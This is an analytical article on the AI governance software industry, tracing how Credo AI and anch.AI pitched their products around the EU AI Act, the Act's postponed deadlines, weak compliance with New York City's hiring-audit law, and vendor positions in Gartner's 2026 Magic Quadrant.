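In September 2026, Credo AI added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to the platform. Before certifying an agent, AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, tests it for problems such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack the agent. An independent auditor then reviews the evidence, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Credo AI describes its part as building "a stronger path to independent audit". This role is more modest than the Seal of Good AI and easier to defend, because Credo AI helps the customer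 prepare but someone else decides whether the agent passes.

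## How did governance startups position themselves before the EU AI Act?

In 2022, governance startups were selling software for laws that legislators had not finished writing. The Swedish startup anch.AI tied its product to the EU AI Act, while Credo AI mostly offered its software as preparation for whatever rules arrived. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had still not taken effect in December 2026. By then a competitor had bought anch.AI, and Credo AI was promoting its software mainly as a way to control AI agents.

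### Two pitches

Anna Felländer founded anch.AI in Stockholm in 2018 as the AI Sustainability Center, a research and consulting think tank. The company switched to software in 2021, and in January 2022 it announced a $2.1 million seed round led by Benhamou Global Ventures, a Californian venture firm. Silicon Canals reported that the company warned in its press release of fines of up to 6% of global turnover or €30 million under the coming EU rules.

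Felländer expected "exploding demand" for help with the EU law, which she dated to 2024, and said anch.AI aimed to become "the perceived market leader" on both sides of the Atlantic before the end of 2022. Both remarks come from *Anch.ai Nabs $2.1M to Accelerate Ethical AI Governance*, a news article reposted by the investor Benhamou Global Ventures. More than 20 organisations had used anch.AI's tools by the time of the article. To meet its goal, the company needed customers to buy long before the law, by her dates, required them to do anything.

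When Credo AI announced its Series A four months later, its release referred to "emerging AI governance regulations, benchmarks and standards" and promised to support new rules globally, but did not name the EU AI Act. This was the safer pitch for an American company whose two named customers were also American, because it did not depend on any one legislature. But it gave buyers no deadline or fine to worry about.

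The startups' products were more alike than their pitches. anch.AI sold subscriptions to a self-assessment dashboard. A customer's staff described an AI project, saw which risks it raised, such as discrimination or privacy intrusion, and got a list of actions to reduce them. Felländer said that competitors worked from a "siloed tech/AI perspective" and missed the legal and business side. The article listed Credo AI among those competitors, although Credo AI made the same complaint about MLOps vendors. Felländer also offered customers "credible third-party validation", but this promise had the same weakness as Credo AI's claim of independence, because the customer paid for the assessment and supplied the answers.

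Anch.AI and Credo AI both claimed to be first. A partner at Benhamou Global Ventures called anch.AI's platform "industry-first", while CDO Magazine's *Former AI Sustainability Center anch.AI Secures US$2.1 Million in Seed Funding* called it, more narrowly, the first "horizontally integrated" one. Credo AI called its own the world's first "Responsible AI" governance platform. There was no agreed product category, so each vendor could define its own and claim to be first in it. Monitaur, a competitor that started in 2019, wrote years later in *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* that there "wasn't even a category yet" for its product.

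Companies also had an alternative to buying a platform. On 23 March 2022, researchers at the universities of Oxford and Bologna published capAI, a procedure for carrying out the conformity assessment in the draft Act. CMS's *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, an article by a law firm, describes its three parts:

- an internal review protocol, which staff follow from the system's design through to its operation;
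- a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems;
- an optional scorecard to show customers how the company has handled ethical problems.

A company could follow capAI with its own staff and ordinary documents. CMS doubted that small firms would have the people or money to do so, and those firms might find a platform worth paying for. Credo AI and anch.AI were selling a way to save labour at least as much as knowledge of the law, which anyone could read.

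### Credo AI's policy work

Credo AI also tried to influence the rules. In Madrona's interview, Singh said she was actively involved with the European Commission on the Act, and with work on AI rules in Britain, Singapore and Canada. She thought regulators had little capacity to keep up with AI and were looking to companies like hers for help.

Singh, who sat on the US national advisory committee, asked Congress to make reporting compulsory. In her September 2022 testimony, she said companies were reluctant to publish test results because they couldn't tell whether their numbers were good or bad compared with those of competitors. If everyone had to report, she argued, the results would supply benchmarks that regulators could turn into enforceable standards.

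In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, prepared for a Senate forum on 29 November 2023, Singh (2023) wanted companies to disclose what percentage of their investment went to AI safety and governance, how they had evaluated the risks of their systems, and how they governed them before and after release. She also saw value in an independent federal agency or a cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI. Companies would get a grace period in supervised "sandboxes", where they could test their compliance without immediate penalties.

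Such laws would have enlarged Credo AI's market, since companies required to report on their AI systems need a way to produce the reports. The Senate statement recommended one of Credo AI's own products, AI Trust Reports, as a way to provide the transparency it called for.

Singh answered that companies themselves wanted guidance. She testified that Credo AI "repeatedly" heard from businesses that they wanted their systems to be compliant, safe and fair, and that clearer policy would make this easier. She called the idea that regulation would drive American companies offshore "a false premise". However, Credo AI mostly talks to businesses already interested in governance software, so their views are weak evidence of what companies in general want. Her argument about benchmarks is stronger because it doesn't depend on who her customers are. Clear standards could also have hurt Credo AI by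 making it easier for competitors to write their own versions of its Policy Packs.

### A product for an unfinished law

By early 2023, Singh was referring to the EU AI Act by name. She told Madrona to think of it as "10x" the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had forced companies around the world to change how they handle personal data. She expected the Act to take effect that year and to be enforced within the next two.

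Yet in the same interview she said that compliance and brand risk were "a little bit secondary" for companies, whose main concern was whether they could compete with AI. When she listed three reasons why customers bought the platform, she put compliance last, after standardising governance across scattered teams and getting an overview of AI risk. The exception was human resources, which had recently become one of her strongest sectors, especially because of new regulations, she said. In other sectors, if customers had reasons to buy besides compliance, Credo AI's sales would depend less on the EU's timetable.

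In October 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, Credo AI released its EU AI Act Readiness Pack. For example, a bank with a model for personal loans would first enter the model in a register, and the software would show its risk category under the draft Act, in this case high-risk. The software would then list the draft's requirements for that use, give the model a "readiness score", and show which requirements the bank had yet to meet.

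Credo AI's announcements gave no formula for the score. If it was the share of requirements met, a bank that had met 18 of 20 would score 90%, even if one of the two unmet requirements was that a person be able to stop the system. The Act requires a high-risk system to meet all the requirements that apply to it, so the list of gaps was probably more useful than the score.

Credo AI was fairly careful about what it promised. It sold "readiness" and limited the pack to core requirements it thought would probably also be useful under other countries' rules. The Act's details were still changing. Credo AI warned customers of fines of up to €40 million or 7% of global revenue, compared with €30 million or 6% in the original proposal. A disclaimer said the information was not legal advice and that customers had to consult a lawyer. The company was less careful in calling the pack the first governance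 product made for the Act, since anch.AI had been selling its platform as preparation for the same law 21 months earlier.

### The postponement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, with those that mattered most to governance vendors coming late. Providers of high-risk systems for uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission proposed amendments, including a delay, on 19 November 2025. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

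National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and a summary by CMS give the following dates:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, and rules on staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
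| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, after postponement |

The deadline for the listed uses therefore moved back 16 months. A customer that bought the Readiness Pack when it came out would have had more than four years to prepare, while one that did nothing until the summer of 2026 faced no penalty for waiting. The duties that started on time can still require work, but labelling a deepfake or telling someone they are talking to a chatbot takes much less documentation than a conformity assessment.

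CMS attributes the EU AI Act's delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries being slow to set up national authorities. The British government's data-ethics centre had warned in 2021 that there were no standard methods for checking AI systems, and Singh had told Congress much the same in 2022. The lack of standards supported Credo AI's argument that companies needed its help, but it also held back the law that was supposed to make them seek that help.

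### New York's law as a test

New York City's law on hiring software is better evidence of how much demand a law creates, because it is already in effect. The city council passed it as Local Law 144 in late 2021. It took effect on 5 July 2023 after two delays, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

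An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, like the 0.75 for women in the loan example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very low one.

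For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York, only 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only after someone had applied.

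The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs, which complies with the law but brings no business to auditors or software vendors.

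Some employers apparently paid for audits and kept them private. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients with covered systems had declined to publish the results. This may make financial sense, because a single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, which is consistent with employers hiding bad results but doesn't prove it.

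A larger collection shows more mixed results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so some employers did publish unflattering figures. But the researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software at more than 98%. That difference is very large, even though some of the software falls outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

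Three firms produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI, a governance vendor that competes with Credo AI, and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, or about nine reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. Quality varied, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the applicants' scores in some audits had come from a random number generator. An employer that can satisfy the law with such an audit has little reason to pay for a careful one.

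Singh had asked in early 2023 how the city would enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports these figures and says the department accepted most of the recommendations. Demand may grow if enforcement does, though DLA Piper advises employers on such laws and so has an interest in predicting stricter enforcement.

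Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence that regulation alone brings customers. The EU AI Act should help vendors more, because its maximum fines are far larger and it puts most duties on the provider of a system, which has the data and documentation. New York regulates only employers, most of which rent their tools. But providers in the EU will also assess most high-risk systems themselves, so a great deal will depend on whether national authorities check their work.

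### The market in 2025 and 2026

Raghunathan observed in *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 05* (May 2023) that many governance firms had "remarkably similar products". Raghunathan, who runs a database of such startups, suggested that few might remain once customers had chosen, and that larger companies might buy some of the others.

Fairly AI, a Canadian startup, later bought anch.AI and renamed the combined company Asenion. Benhamou Global Ventures' announcement, *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, gives no price, but it describes anch.AI's method as nine years old and begun in 2016, which suggests that the sale was around 2025. Felländer became president of the European business, and the merged company was still selling a "fast-track to the EU AI Act". This outcome was far from leading the market on two continents by the end of 2022, though the sale doesn't show that anch.AI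 had failed.

AuditBoard, a GRC vendor whose software handles audit and risk management, entered Credo AI's market by buying the governance startup FairNow, an acquisition reported in TechIntelPro's *AuditBoard Acquires FairNow to Expand AI Governance*. In January 2026, the Swiss governance company LatticeFlow AI bought AI Sonar, whose software finds AI that employees use without their employer's knowledge.

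Other startups were still raising money in anticipation of the EU's deadlines. Modulos, a Zurich startup founded in 2018, raised CHF 8.7 million from existing investors to prepare for growing demand, and Silicon Canals singled out the August 2026 deadline as a reason. Modulos's chief executive said the market was becoming "mission-critical overnight". The EU then postponed the main deadline by 16 months. Modulos also covers other standards, so the delay did not necessarily stop its sales, but it removed European customers' most urgent reason to sign.

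On 16 June 2026, the research firm Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms. The chart places vendors by the "completeness" of their vision and their "ability to execute", which covers the product as well as matters such as sales and customer service. Leaders are strong on both, Challengers are stronger on execution, Visionaries are stronger on vision, and Niche Players are strong on neither.

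Gartner had identified more than 100 vendors advertising AI governance features. Its *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a companion report, assessed 13 vendors, including Credo AI but not Asenion or Modulos.

Gartner named Credo AI a Visionary. According to OneTrust, a competitor, in its *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026 Report*, Credo AI and Monitaur sit below the other Visionaries on the chart, which means Gartner rated their ability to execute lower. The result was less favorable than Forrester's in 2025, which placed Credo AI among the leaders. Holistic AI was a Challenger and said it had the highest risk and compliance score of the 13 vendors, 3.90 out of 5. Saidot, a Finnish startup, was a Niche Player.

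IBM was in the strongest position. It advertises in its *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* that its product combines AI governance with GRC functions, so it covers both sides of the gap that Credo AI set out to bridge. SAP and ServiceNow, also large business-software companies, were among the 13 too. They can offer governance to customers who already use their systems, while a startup has to win each customer separately.

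Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* presents the chart as proof that governance is a separate discipline. The same page quotes Gartner's prediction that 75% of AI platforms will include governance and responsible-AI features by 2027. The prediction supports Credo AI's view that companies need such features, but it also means many companies may get them from a supplier they already have.

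Credo AI's own pitch has also changed. In the invitation to its October 2026 summit, the company focused on AI agents and called governance "the only path to trusting" them. Its addition of AIUC-1, the private standard for agents, fits this approach, since customers can adopt it without waiting for the EU.
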